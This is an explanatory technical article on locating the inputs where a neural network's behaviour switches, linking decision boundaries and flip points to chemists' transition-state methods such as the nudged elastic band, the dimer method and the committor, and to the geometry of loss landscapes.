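# Locating the inputs at which a neural network's behaviour switches

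## What is a switch in behaviour, and which inputs are critical?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, its input, into another, its output. Training sets the constants inside the function, called weights. After training, the same input always gives the same scores. A trained network usually responds in one recognisable way over a wide range of inputs, called a regime. For example, an image classifier labels a whole family of similar photographs "dog", or a chatbot answers cooking questions. At the edge of a regime, a small change in the input can change the response, so that the label becomes "deer" or the chatbot declines to answer. A switching point is an input on that edge, where two behaviours have equal scores.

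The idea has several names. Machine learning researchers call it a classifier's decision boundary, and Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, call the inputs on that boundary flip points. Mathematicians who study systems that change over time call it a separatrix. Chemists use a narrower notion, the transition state.

In all of this, the weights stay fixed while something else varies. Abrupt changes during training, when a network gains an ability within a short stretch of weight updates, are a separate subject because the function itself changes. A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, and its answers may change suddenly as examples are added. This counts as a switch in the input because the weights stay the same.

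### From input to output in a language model

Much of the research concerns language models that use the transformer, the design behind current chatbots. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation step by step. The input is a text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer adds to the vector the result of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the result of a feed-forward step, which works on one position at a time.

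Each layer adds to the vector, so researchers treat it as a running total and call it the residual stream. The stream after a layer equals the stream before it plus the attention update and the feed-forward update (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). An activation is the vector that a network computes at some layer for a given input. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each vector in its stream has 4,096 numbers.

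After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The model then samples the next token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

Researchers can also intervene partway through the network's computation by adding a steering vector to the residual stream to push the output towards some behaviour. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes a common way to compute this vector, which is to subtract the average activation for texts that do not show a concept from the average for texts that do. Steering then replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and the number α is the steering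 strength.

### The margin and the switching set

Take two behaviours, A and B, and let z_A(x) and z_B(x) be the network's scores for them on input x. The margin is the difference:

g(x) = z_A(x) − z_B(x)

The network favours A where g is positive and B where g is negative. The switching set is the set of all inputs with g(x) = 0. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) define the border between two image labels this way in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, using the labels' logits as the scores.

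If there are more than two options, the two tied scores must also exceed all the others, as Yousefzadeh and O'Leary require. The margin must also change sign. For example, g(x) = x² reaches zero at one point but is never negative, so nothing switches there. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary mention this exception and consider it extremely unlikely in practice. The definition in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) excludes it by requiring that inputs of both classes exist arbitrarily close to any point on the border between them.

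An input of n numbers has n degrees of freedom, and the equation g(x) = 0 removes one. Suppose g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₂ − 3. Then x₂ can take any value, but x₁ must equal 3 − 2x₂, so the solutions form a line in the plane. With three numbers they form a surface in space, and with n numbers a surface of n − 1 dimensions. The same is true of a smooth curved g near any solution where its gradient (the vector of its slopes) is not zero, because there we can still solve for one coordinate in terms of the others. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the switching set between two labels has 3,071 dimensions.

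An input drawn at random will practically never land on the surface, because a surface has no volume. But if g is continuous, every unbroken path from an input with positive margin to one with negative margin crosses the surface.

Because tokens are discrete, there may be no prompt for which g is exactly zero. The surface where g is zero still exists in the continuous space of token vectors, with real texts as isolated points on both sides of it. In practice, the critical inputs are pairs of nearly identical prompts whose margins have opposite signs.

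The choice of scores is also less obvious. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu et al., 2025) places a language model's border at the prompts for which two complete outputs are equally probable and no other output is more probable. It estimates roughly 10^169,790 possible regions for one model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and texts of up to 32,768 tokens, so its method compares only a limited number of sampled outputs for each prompt. The paper's definition of the border is exact but too fine for most questions about behaviour, because a refusal can have thousands of wordings and a tie between two of them is not an interesting switch. The better margin for these questions is log P(A|x) − log P(B|x), where P(A|x) is the total probability of every output that counts as A. Usually one can only estimate this margin, by sampling outputs and sorting them. Where the behaviours differ in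 a single word, such as "Yes" and "No", the two logits are enough.

### Measuring abruptness

If A and B are the only options, softmax gives A the probability 1/(1 + exp(−g)). With other options present, the same formula gives A's share of the probability that A and B have between them. Now follow a straight line through a switching point, and from here let x be the distance along that line, with zero at the switching point. If the margin rises at a steady rate k, then

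p = 1/(1 + exp(−kx))

This is an S-shaped curve that passes through one half at x = 0. It reaches 90% where kx = ln 9, about 2.2, and 10% where kx is about −2.2, so the zone between them is about 4.4/k wide. That is 0.11 for k = 40 and 2.2 for k = 2. Whether 0.11 is narrow depends on the scale of the inputs. If two ordinary inputs lie 10 units apart, a zone of 0.11 covers about 1% of the distance between them, and a zone of 2.2 covers about 22%.

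The formula assumes a steady rate, and real curves follow it only roughly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the probability of a concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength rises. They tested language models of many sizes and found the same shape in most cases. In the exceptions, the text sometimes broke down because punctuation had become the most likely next token.

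The rate k also depends on direction. It is greatest at right angles to the switching set and zero along it, so the same switching point can look abrupt on one path and gentle on another. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports a related result, but it measures curvature (second derivatives) rather than k. In that study, tiny changes to a steering vector along a few "sharp" directions could cause large, erratic swings in a language model's behaviour, although those directions accounted for only 1–5% of the vector's squared length.

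If a classifier outputs only its top label, that output jumps at every border, however small k is. Such a jump is therefore not evidence that the border is sharp, which has to be judged from the probabilities.

### Four places to look for a switch

The most obvious place to look for a switch is the input. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave models such as Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 worked examples of a persona answering yes-or-no questions, then measured the probability that the next answer would match the persona. As the number of examples grew, this probability changed slowly at first, then quickly around a transition point, where it was typically near one half, and then levelled off.

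An activation can also lie at a border. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found that activations from refusals and compliant answers fall into separate regions in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Moving the activation at a single token position into the refusal region made the model refuse a harmless request.

In generated text, the input varies with position, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. One can stop at any point, let the model finish the text many times, and measure the share of continuations that end in behaviour A. If that share is 90% before a certain token and 15% after it, the switch happened at that token, even if the visible change comes much later.

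Finally, the text can stay the same while a setting changes. The usual example is temperature, a number T by which the software divides every logit before applying softmax. The margin becomes g/T and the zone becomes 4.4T/k wide, so lowering T from 1 to 0.05 makes a border with k = 2 as steep as one with k = 40. For a single choice between two tokens, changing T does not move the switching point. Over a long text, though, small changes at every step add up, and the overall behaviour may well switch at a particular temperature.

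These places depend on each other. Bigelow and colleagues propose that the log-odds of the persona are a sum of two terms, one shifted by steering and the other changed by the examples in the prompt. In this account, the switching set is the curve of combinations of prompt length and steering strength at which the sum is zero. Near that curve, a slight change to either control switches the model from one regime to the other.

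### Basins, ridges and saddle points

Part of the vocabulary comes from physics. An energy landscape assigns an energy to each state of a physical system, such as an arrangement of atoms, and can be pictured as terrain, with height representing energy. Doliwa and Heuer, in *Energy Barriers and Activated Dynamics in a Supercooled Lennard-Jones Liquid*, define a basin in the standard way, as all the arrangements from which the steepest downhill path leads to the same minimum. A ridge called the separatrix runs between neighbouring basins. The barrier is the height the system has to climb on the lowest route across. That route crosses the ridge at its lowest point, a saddle point, where the ground is level but falls away towards the valleys on both sides and rises in both directions along the ridge.

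The energy E(x, y) = (x² − 1)² + y² shows the difference between the ridge and the saddle. Its two minima are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), both at height 0. Every state with positive x rolls down to the first and every state with negative x to the second, so the separatrix is the whole line x = 0. The lowest point on this line is (0, 0), at height 1, which is the only saddle. The point (0, 3) is on the same line at height 10. The energy slopes steeply along the ridge there, so the point is not a saddle, but a small push to the left or right still decides which minimum the system reaches. Every point on the ridge is a switching point in this sense.

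Chemists care about the saddle because heat drives their systems, and at low temperatures these cross far less often at higher points than at the saddle. When there are several saddles between two minima, *Construction of a Pathway Map on a Complicated Energy Landscape* (2019) places the barrier at the lowest. *Modeling and Computation of Liquid Crystals* (2021) equates the transition state with that saddle, and specialised algorithms exist for finding it.

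Heat does not move a neural network's input. A tester can change the input in any direction and mostly wants to find the nearest border, which may be far from any saddle. In the example above, the ridge is half a unit from the state (0.5, 3), while the saddle is more than three units away.

A separatrix need not contain any stationary points. In *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, Dabholkar and Barak (2025) built a system whose state circles forever and settles at a radius of either 1 or 3. The separatrix is the circle of radius 2, where the state keeps moving, so a search for points where motion stops does not find the separatrix. Their method mainly targets recurrent networks, whose internal state evolves step by step, so the terms basin and separatrix apply literally. UniReps' *Separatrix Locator* reports that the method also worked on a recurrent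 network of 668 units, whose separatrix has 667 dimensions. In that network, the smallest perturbation that changed the outcome did not point toward the other stable state.

An ordinary classifier computes its answer in a single pass, with no state descending an energy function. It does have a margin, but the margin's gradient is nonzero at an ordinary switching point, whereas the gradient at a saddle is zero by definition. Transformers fall in between. Finlayson and colleagues describe attracting basins because successive layers move nearby activations closer together, as if each layer were a time step. Liang and colleagues also describe a landscape, but its height is the squared gap between the two most likely outputs, so the border lies at the bottom of a valley instead of along a ridge.

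### Why researchers look for switching points

One reason to find these inputs is to explain decisions, since the smallest change that alters a decision shows concretely what the decision depended on. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary imagine a bond court judge who can see which changes in an arrestee's features would turn "release" into "detain". *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020) applies the same idea to auditing, and finding the closest flip point for its models took less than a second on a 2017 laptop. Such an explanation is faithful to the network even if the network's decision boundary is unreasonable.

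An input's distance to the border may also help show whether to trust its classification. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's tests, wrongly classified inputs tended to lie much closer to the border than correctly classified ones, while many errors had very high softmax scores. But correctly classified inputs can also lie close to the border. Paiton and colleagues took 100 images that their classifiers labelled correctly and looked for the border along many mutually perpendicular directions. For an ordinarily trained network, the changes needed to reach it became visible to the eye only beyond about the fiftieth direction.

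Ordinary tests usually miss such failures because they draw inputs from expected use. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one request in a million. A test of 10,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of including one of those requests, but a service that handles 100 million requests a day would give about 100 harmful answers daily. A search that follows the margin towards zero can find these cases without relying on random sampling.

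Finding a failure doesn't show how common it is. A border may lie very close to a photograph but in a direction that camera noise never moves it, so the failure almost never happens by accident. The failure's frequency depends on the probability that a real input falls on the far side of the border. When that probability is too small for ordinary sampling to detect, statisticians call the failure a rare event. They estimate its probability by sampling in a way that makes the failure happen often, then correcting for the resulting bias.

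## How do chemists and physicists locate the transition between two stable states?

A chemical reaction takes a group of atoms from one stable arrangement to another. The atoms spend almost all of their time vibrating near an energy minimum and very little crossing between minima, so a direct simulation mostly computes vibration. Goswami (2025), in *Efficient Exploration of Chemical Kinetics*, plots a simulated particle that moves around in one energy valley, reaches the ridge, and crosses it back and forth several times before settling on the far side. Most methods in this field calculate where the crossing happens instead of simulating the vibration that precedes it.

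One landscape can illustrate all of them:

E(x, y) = (x² − 1)² + 2y²

This is the earlier double well with steeper sides. The minima are still at (±1, 0), and the saddle is still at (0, 0), one unit higher. The force is the negative gradient, F = (4x(1 − x²), −4y). The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature. Here it is the diagonal matrix diag(12x² − 4, 4), which equals diag(−4, 4) at the saddle and diag(8, 4) at both minima. A stationary point with exactly one direction of negative curvature is a first-order saddle point.

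Lewis and Pang (2009), in *Level Set Methods for Finding Critical Points of Mountain Pass Type*, define the lowest route between two states precisely. Each continuous path between the states has a highest energy, and the pass is at the lowest of these maxima. In the double well, every path from one minimum to the other crosses the line x = 0, where the energy is 1 + 2y², so no path can stay below 1. The straight path reaches a maximum of exactly 1, at the saddle, so the barrier is 1. Lewis and Pang also cite a theorem that if a path with the lowest maximum exists and its highest point lies above both ends, the gradient is zero at that point. A search for points of zero force can therefore find a pass.

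### Why the height of the barrier sets the rate

A system at temperature T visits a state of energy E with a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and kT is the average energy that heat gives to one vibration. The system is therefore exp(−ΔE/kT) times as likely to be at the saddle as at the minimum, where ΔE is the barrier. With ΔE = 1 and kT = 0.1, this factor is exp(−10), or about 4.5 in 100,000, which is roughly the chance that a single vibration towards the ridge crosses it. Halving the temperature lowers the chance to about 2 in a billion.

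Transition state theory turns this factor into a rate. It places a dividing surface through the saddle, assumes that the system is in thermal equilibrium up to that surface and never turns back after crossing it, and counts crossings per unit of time. The harmonic version also replaces the energy near the minimum and near the saddle with quadratic functions. Goswami (2026), in *A Tutorial Review of Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, gives the resulting formula:

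rate = (product of frequencies at the minimum / product of frequencies at the saddle) × exp(−ΔE/kT)

The product at the saddle leaves out the unstable direction because the particle doesn't vibrate along it. For a particle of mass 1 in the double well, the frequencies are √8/2π and √4/2π at the minimum, and √4/2π at the saddle. The two √4/2π terms cancel, leaving √8/2π, or about 0.45 attempts per unit of time. The rate is 0.45 × exp(−10), about one crossing every 49,000 units of time. Doubling a frequency at the minimum only doubles the rate, while raising the barrier from 1 to 1.2 divides it by more than seven, so chemists put a lot of work into finding the saddle accurately.

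The same factor determines how closely the crossings cluster around the saddle. Crossings at the point (0, y) are rarer than at the saddle by a factor of exp(−2y²/kT), so at kT = 0.1 about 95% of them pass within 0.31 of the saddle. Transition state theory tends to overestimate rates because it assumes that the particle never turns back, which the recrossings in the 2025 simulation violate.

### A chain between two known states

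Chemists who know both stable states usually use the nudged elastic band method to look for the minimum energy path between them. This path runs from the saddle down the steepest slope to the minimum on each side, so the force has no component perpendicular to it. In the double well, the path is the stretch of the x axis between the two minima.

The method places a chain of copies of the system, called images, between the two states. The end images R₀ and R_P stay at the minima, and springs link each image to its neighbours. As Goswami's review explains, a plain chain of this sort goes wrong in two ways. The true force pulls images downhill along the path, so they slide into the valleys and leave the pass empty. Where the path bends, the springs pull images sideways, so the chain cuts the corner over higher ground. The band avoids both problems by keeping only the part of the true force that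 is perpendicular to the path and only the part of the spring force that lies along it:

F_i = F(R_i) − [F(R_i)·τ_i] τ_i + K(|R_{i+1} − R_i| − |R_i − R_{i−1}|) τ_i

Here τ_i is a unit vector along the path at image i, and K is the stiffness of the springs. Current programs usually calculate τ_i using only the higher-energy neighbour, because averaging the directions to both neighbours can put kinks in the chain.

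Suppose the chain has three movable images, at (−0.5, 0.4), (0, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.4). The true force on the left one is (−1.5, −1.6), and its path direction is (1, 0). The projection removes the −1.5 component, which would pull the image back into the left valley, and keeps the −1.6 component, which pushes it towards the valley floor. The gap to the image on its right is 0.5 and the gap to the left end of the chain is 0.64, so the springs add a slight leftward pull of 0.14K. If each image moves by a tenth of its force at every step, all three y values shrink by 40% per step, from 0.4 to about 0.002 in ten steps.

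The middle image in this chain ends up on the saddle only because of the symmetry. With four movable images, evenly spaced, the chain settles at x = −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The highest energy among them is 0.92, so we would underestimate the barrier by 8%, and at kT = 0.1 we would overestimate the rate by a factor of 2.2. The remedy is the climbing image. The program removes the springs from the highest image and reverses the component of the true force along the path:

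F_climb = F − 2(F·τ)τ

At (0.2, 0), the true force is 0.77 towards the right-hand minimum. Reversing this force pushes the image left and uphill until it reaches (0, 0), where the force is zero. In *NeuralNEB*, Schreiner, Bhowmik and colleagues (2022) relax the ordinary band before letting an image climb, because an image that climbs too early can pull the chain off the correct path.

Lewis and Pang track only two points instead of a chain. If the double well is flooded to level 0.5, it holds two separate pools, whose closest points are (−0.54, 0) and (0.54, 0). At level 0.99 the closest points are at x = −0.07 and 0.07, and at level 1 the pools meet at the saddle. One can therefore find the saddle by bisecting on the level, raising it while the pools are separate and lowering it once they have merged. The hard part is telling whether two points lie in the same pool, which is easy to see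 in two dimensions but difficult to determine in hundreds.

### Climbing from one known state

Often a chemist knows only the starting state and wants to find out where it can lead. Henkelman and Jónsson published the dimer method for this problem in 1999. A dimer is a pair of copies of the system, R₁ = R − (δ/2)N and R₂ = R + (δ/2)N, a small distance δ apart along a direction N of length 1. The forces on the two copies give the curvature along N:

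C = [F(R₁) − F(R₂)]·N / δ

The program rotates the dimer until C is as low as possible, so that N points along the softest direction, and then moves the midpoint with a modified force:

F_dimer = F(R) − 2[F(R)·N]N

At (−0.5, 0.1) in the double well, the curvature is −1 along x and 4 along y, so the dimer lines up with x. The true force there is (−1.5, −0.4). The modified force is (1.5, −0.4), whose x component points up towards the ridge and whose y component points down towards the valley floor. The formula for the modified force is the same as the climbing image's, with N in place of the path direction. The method avoids computing the whole Hessian, which takes about six force evaluations per atom by finite differences. The rotations still take a lot of computation. Goswami's review puts a typical search at 20 to 50 moves, each with 5 to 15 rotations.

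The search still converges near the saddle if N is off by less than 45°. Close to the saddle of the double well, the true force is about (4x, −4y). If N makes an angle θ with the x axis, the distance to the saddle shrinks at a relative rate of 4 cos 2θ. The search approaches fastest at θ = 0, circles the saddle at 45° and moves away from it beyond that. *Enhanced Climbing Image Nudged Elastic Band Method with Hessian Eigenmode Alignment* (Goswami, Gunde and Jónsson, 2026) derives the same 45° limit.

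The search is most likely to go wrong at the start. At the minimum of the double well the force is zero and the softest direction is y, with curvature 4 against 8 for x. Following y uphill leads up the side of the valley, where there is no pass. The x direction becomes the softest only once x is between −0.82 and 0.82. While all curvatures are positive, the usual rule is to follow only the reversed force along N. Under this rule, a search from (−0.9, 0.1) climbs the side wall forever, but one from (−0.7, 0.1) moves towards the saddle.

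Programs begin the search for a saddle point by displacing the atoms. *Saddle Search*, a page in the manual of the simulation program EON, describes a random displacement of the atoms around a chosen centre and an energy limit above which the program abandons the search. Users repeat the search from many random displacements and collect the saddle points they find.

### How the searches fail

The chain and the dimer have different weaknesses, which Goswami, Gunde and Jónsson describe before combining the two. The chain can take a great many iterations on a flat surface, where the forces are too small to guide it, or on a rough one, where they change sharply between neighbouring images. It also needs a sensible starting path. In one of the examples they give, a program had renumbered the hydrogen atoms in the end states to shorten the straight-line distance between them. The starting path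 then sent a hydrogen atom through the middle of a carbon–carbon bond, which created an enormous false barrier. A dimer search needs no path, but it can arrive at a saddle that belongs to another reaction or one that has already been found. A fair estimate of the computation it needs has to include these wasted runs. *ASPIRE* (2026), which compares random-start dimer searches with a method that learns where to start, counts the force calls from failed and duplicate searches.

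The hybrid method uses the chain to find roughly the right pass, then moves the climbing image with the dimer method for short stretches. It switches back to the chain if the softest direction is too far out of line with the path. On 24 molecular reactions it needed 5,712 force evaluations, against 13,920 for the climbing-image band alone. On 59 rearrangements of seven platinum atoms on a platinum surface it reduced the average computation by 31%, but seven of them took more computation, by up to 18%. In the molecular tests, the amount of computation depended mainly on how far the initial guess was from the saddle, and hardly at all on the height of the barrier.

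A search can also stop in the wrong place. In *GPRidge*, Goswami, Masterov and colleagues (2026) checked whether each returned structure had a small enough force and exactly one negative curvature. The climbing-image band failed this test on 6 of 24 reactions. Five structures still had too much force, and one had two negative curvatures, which means that a lower route exists nearby. The plain dimer passed on 17 of 20 reactions, although it started from the top of an already computed path. The climbing-image band had only eight movable images. A band with 18 met the force criterion on all 24 reactions, but it used about 1,000 evaluations per reaction, and nobody checked the curvature of its results.

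The number of evaluations matters when each one is a quantum-mechanical calculation that takes minutes or hours. The paper's own method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that draws a smooth surface through the energies and forces computed so far. It then searches on that surface, which is quick to evaluate, computes the true energy where the search leads, and refits. This method passed the test on all 24 reactions with 1,215 evaluations in total. Methods that search a fitted surface don't always do best, however. On the other 20 reactions, Sella, a program without a Gaussian process, passed on 18 and needed fewer evaluations.

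A surrogate also has to be accurate near the transition, where data are scarcest. Schreiner and colleagues trained neural networks to predict molecular energies and then used them in elastic-band searches for reaction paths. With networks trained only on stable molecules, the searches converged for just 23% of reactions, and the average barrier error was 3.4 electronvolts. Training on structures around known reaction paths reduced the error to 0.13 electronvolts. That is still about five times kT at room temperature, so the estimated rate could be wrong by a factor of 150.

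### The committor

A saddle point is a feature of the energy alone. The committor, by contrast, describes what the system will do. For two outcomes A and B it is

q(x) = the probability that a process started at x reaches B before A

*Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis* (Mori, Okazaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the direct way to estimate the committor q(x), the probability that a system starting from an arrangement of atoms x reaches state B before state A. One starts many short simulations from x, each with random velocities appropriate to the temperature, and calculates the fraction that reach B first. With 100 runs and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05. The transition state is the set of all x with q(x) = 0.5.

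In the double well, the mirror symmetry between left and right makes q equal to 0.5 on the whole separatrix x = 0, however high up the ridge. Chemists therefore weight the points of this set by exp(−E/kT), which concentrates them around the saddle. Away from the line, q changes fast. Suppose that friction dominates the motion, and let A and B mean reaching x = −1 and x = 1. Then q depends only on x:

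q(x) = ∫ from −1 to x of exp(V(u)/kT) du ÷ ∫ from −1 to 1 of exp(V(u)/kT) du, with V(u) = (u² − 1)²

At kT = 0.1 this gives 0.5 at x = 0, 0.73 at x = 0.1 and 0.89 at x = 0.2. The values follow an S-shaped curve, much like the one for a model's choice between two answers.

When a landscape has one pass, the saddle and the committor put the transition in nearly the same place. Suppose there is a second pass of height 1.1 beside the one of height 1. At kT = 0.1, the higher pass carries about 27% of the crossings if the two are equally wide. If it is three times as wide, it carries slightly more than half, and the lowest saddle is no longer on the main route. The set where q = 0.5 runs through both passes, and the weighting shows how much each one matters. *All Paths All at Once* (2026) gives this as a reason to define the transition by the committor when several channels compete. According to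 *A Priori Sampling of Transition States with Guided Diffusion* (2026), the two definitions agree when one barrier dominates and entropy (roughly, the width of the routes) matters little, but they can differ in large, flexible molecules. *Following the Committor Flow* (2025) finds competing routes by alternating between estimating q from simulations and tracing paths along its gradient. On a test landscape with three wells, it recovered two separate pathways.

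Chemists can also use the committor to check whether they are watching the right variable. They collect arrangements that should be at the top of the barrier according to that variable and estimate q for each. If the variable is good, the values cluster around 0.5. Suppose someone chose y for the double well and collected states with y = 0. The average q would be 0.5, but nearly all the states would sit in one valley or the other, with q close to 0 or 1. When a sodium ion and a chloride ion separate in water, the obvious variable is the distance between them, but Mori and colleagues cite an analysis of 71 candidate variables describing the surrounding water. The density of water between the ions and the number of water molecules bridging them contributed most.

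This takes a lot of computation, because each value of q requires many simulations, and those simulations have to start near the transition. Path sampling and splitting algorithms exist largely to supply such starting points.

### The least improbable path

The instanton describes how a rare event most likely happens, given that it happens at all. Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Numerical computation of rare events via large deviation theory*, review ways to compute it. Consider a system that slides downhill on E while small random kicks of strength kT disturb it. The probability that it stays close to a particular path φ(t) falls roughly as exp(−S/kT), where

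S = ¼ ∫ |dφ/dt + ∇E(φ)|² dt

S, called the action, measures how far the path departs from a free slide, for which dφ/dt = −∇E and S = 0. The instanton is the path with the smallest action among those that produce the event.

For a climb, we can rewrite the integrand using |dφ/dt + ∇E|² = |dφ/dt − ∇E|² + 4(dφ/dt)·∇E. The last term contributes the energy gained to the action, and the term before it is never negative. The action is therefore at least the energy gained, and equals it when dφ/dt = ∇E, meaning the path follows the free slide in reverse at the same speed. From the minimum of the double well to its saddle the action is 1, which at kT = 0.1 again gives a probability factor of exp(−10). Climbing twice as fast raises the action to 1.125, which makes the path about 0.29 times as likely. Crossing the ridge at (0, 0.5) requires an action of at least 1.5. The most likely crossing therefore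 climbs to the lowest saddle and slides down the other side, as transition state theory would suggest.

The instanton is more useful when there is no energy function, as in a model of climate or of an epidemic. The rule that drives the system replaces −∇E, and the smallest action from one stable state to another replaces the barrier. The path up to the pass then generally differs from the path back down. The theory holds for small noise and gives only the exponent. It leaves out the factors multiplying the exponential, which depend on, for example, the width of a pass. In the landscape with two passes, a single instanton over the lower one would miss between a quarter and a half of the crossings.

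### What each method needs

| Method | What one must be able to compute | What one must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Nudged elastic band with climbing image | energy and gradient | two stable states |
| Dimer | gradient | one state, or a rough guess at the saddle |
| Rising level | energy, and whether two points lie in the same pool | two states |
| Committor, by repeated runs | a dynamics that can be run | a test for each of the two outcomes |
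| Instanton | the rule of motion and its noise | a starting state and a target |

If only the energy is available, one can still estimate the gradient by changing one coordinate at a time, which takes one extra evaluation per coordinate, or 3,072 per step for the small colour image. Some saddle searches use only energies, and *All Paths All at Once* builds on one of them, a Monte Carlo method by Tikhonov and Santra.

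## How do a network's loss surfaces differ from physical energy landscapes?

Physics determines the energy of a group of atoms. Two chemists may approximate it differently, but they are estimating the same quantity, and energy differences divided by kT determine relative probabilities that an experiment can check. A neural network has no such predefined quantity, so researchers have to choose a score and the variables it depends on, and each choice gives a different surface.

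Most of the research in this section concerns the usual loss surface, which is the training loss as a function of the weights. A search for switching points holds the weights fixed, so it requires a surface over inputs or activations instead. Take an image classifier with a margin g(x) between "dog" and "deer", and let p be the share of the two classes' combined probability that goes to "dog". If the height is g, the switching set lies partway up a slope. If it is g², the switching set is a valley floor, and if it is p(1 − p), a ridge. Only the ridge resembles the boundary in a chemist's energy landscape, but its height is ¼ everywhere, so it has no lowest pass.

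### Nearly flat paths between trained networks

Chemists expect a barrier between two stable states. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) looked for one between trained networks. For each of many designs, they trained ten networks from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The networks were different solutions, since among the deeper designs any two shared at most 70% of their mistakes. They then stretched a nudged elastic band between pairs of networks, automatically adding points to the band wherever the loss rose too much between neighbouring points.

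| Network and data | Loss at the trained networks | Highest loss on the path | Test error, trained networks | Test error, worst point on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small one-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-40-12, CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

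An untrained network has a loss of 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, so the paths are close to flat by comparison. Their heights are also upper bounds, since a better search might find lower paths.

However, flatness depends on how we scale the loss. The small network's barrier is 0.095, about 25 times the DenseNet's 0.0038. If we plot the logarithm of the loss instead, every zero-slope point stays where it was, but the DenseNet's barrier becomes the higher one, at 1.75 compared with 0.16 for the small network. For a molecule, we can judge which differences in height matter by comparing them with the thermal energy kT, but a loss surface has no equivalent unit.

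Draxler and colleagues attribute the missing barriers to spare capacity and illustrate this with XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two hidden neurons, A and B, are enough to compute it, and swapping their roles gives an equally good network. With only these two neurons, every continuous path from one version to the other passes through networks that get at least one of the four cases wrong. With a third neuron, C, the output can stay correct along the whole path. C takes over B's role, so B can change into a copy of A. A then takes over B's old role, and C drops out. This fits earlier elastic-band work cited in the paper, in which barriers were high with three hidden neurons and disappeared when more were added.

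Reordering the neurons in any hidden layer leaves the network's function unchanged, so a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons has (10!)², or about 13 trillion, copies of each minimum. Molecules have this symmetry too, because two hydrogen atoms are interchangeable, but exchanging them usually means breaking bonds. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (Brea, Simsek and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to exchange two neurons by gradually bringing their incoming weights together, letting all the other weights adjust, until both neurons compute the same thing. At this "permutation point", one of the two is redundant and can take on any role in the layer, so every reordering of the layer can be reached without any further change in loss. The loss there is that of a network with one neuron fewer. If the permutation point is the highest on the path,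 which the paper does not guarantee, the height of the barrier is the extra loss from having one neuron fewer.

Some pairs of trained networks are joined by a straight low-loss path rather than a curved one. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which two networks share the first part of their training and then see the data in different orders. Once the shared part is long enough, the straight line between the finished networks has low loss. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) cite work in which low-loss connections became more prominent after researchers reordered one network's neurons to match the other's.

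The elastic band is a good way to find paths. The climbing image works less well, because where there is hardly a pass, the highest image may mark only a small bump that the search has not yet smoothed away. A rate calculated from that bump would be meaningless. All this concerns weights, and separate experiments are needed to find out whether the inputs that a network treats alike also form one connected region.

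### Flat directions and searches that stop too early

Shifting or rotating a whole molecule in empty space does not change its energy. Chemists know these few flat directions in advance and remove them from their calculations. A large network's loss typically has a great many flat or nearly flat directions, and nobody has a complete list of them.

This causes trouble for searches that use the Hessian H. A Newton search approximates the gradient near the current point as ∇f + Hp, where p is the step, and solves for the step that makes it zero. Another approach slides downhill on ½|∇f|², whose own gradient is H∇f. Both searches come to rest where H∇f = 0. If H has no zero eigenvalue, that can happen only where ∇f = 0. If H has flat directions and the gradient happens to lie along them, H∇f is zero although the surface is still sloping. In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat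 Regions of Deep Network Losses*, Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) call such a point gradient-flat. Their example is

f(x, y) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40

Along y = 0 the slope in x is x³ − 6x + 9, which is zero only at the minimum, x = −3. As x decreases from 3, the slope falls from 18 to 3.3 at x = √2, rises to 14.7 at x = −√2, and then drops to zero at x = −3. A search that starts at x = 3 and only ever reduces the slope therefore stops at x = √2. The curvature in x, 3x² − 6, is zero there, so the Newton equation has no solution and the computed step is zero.

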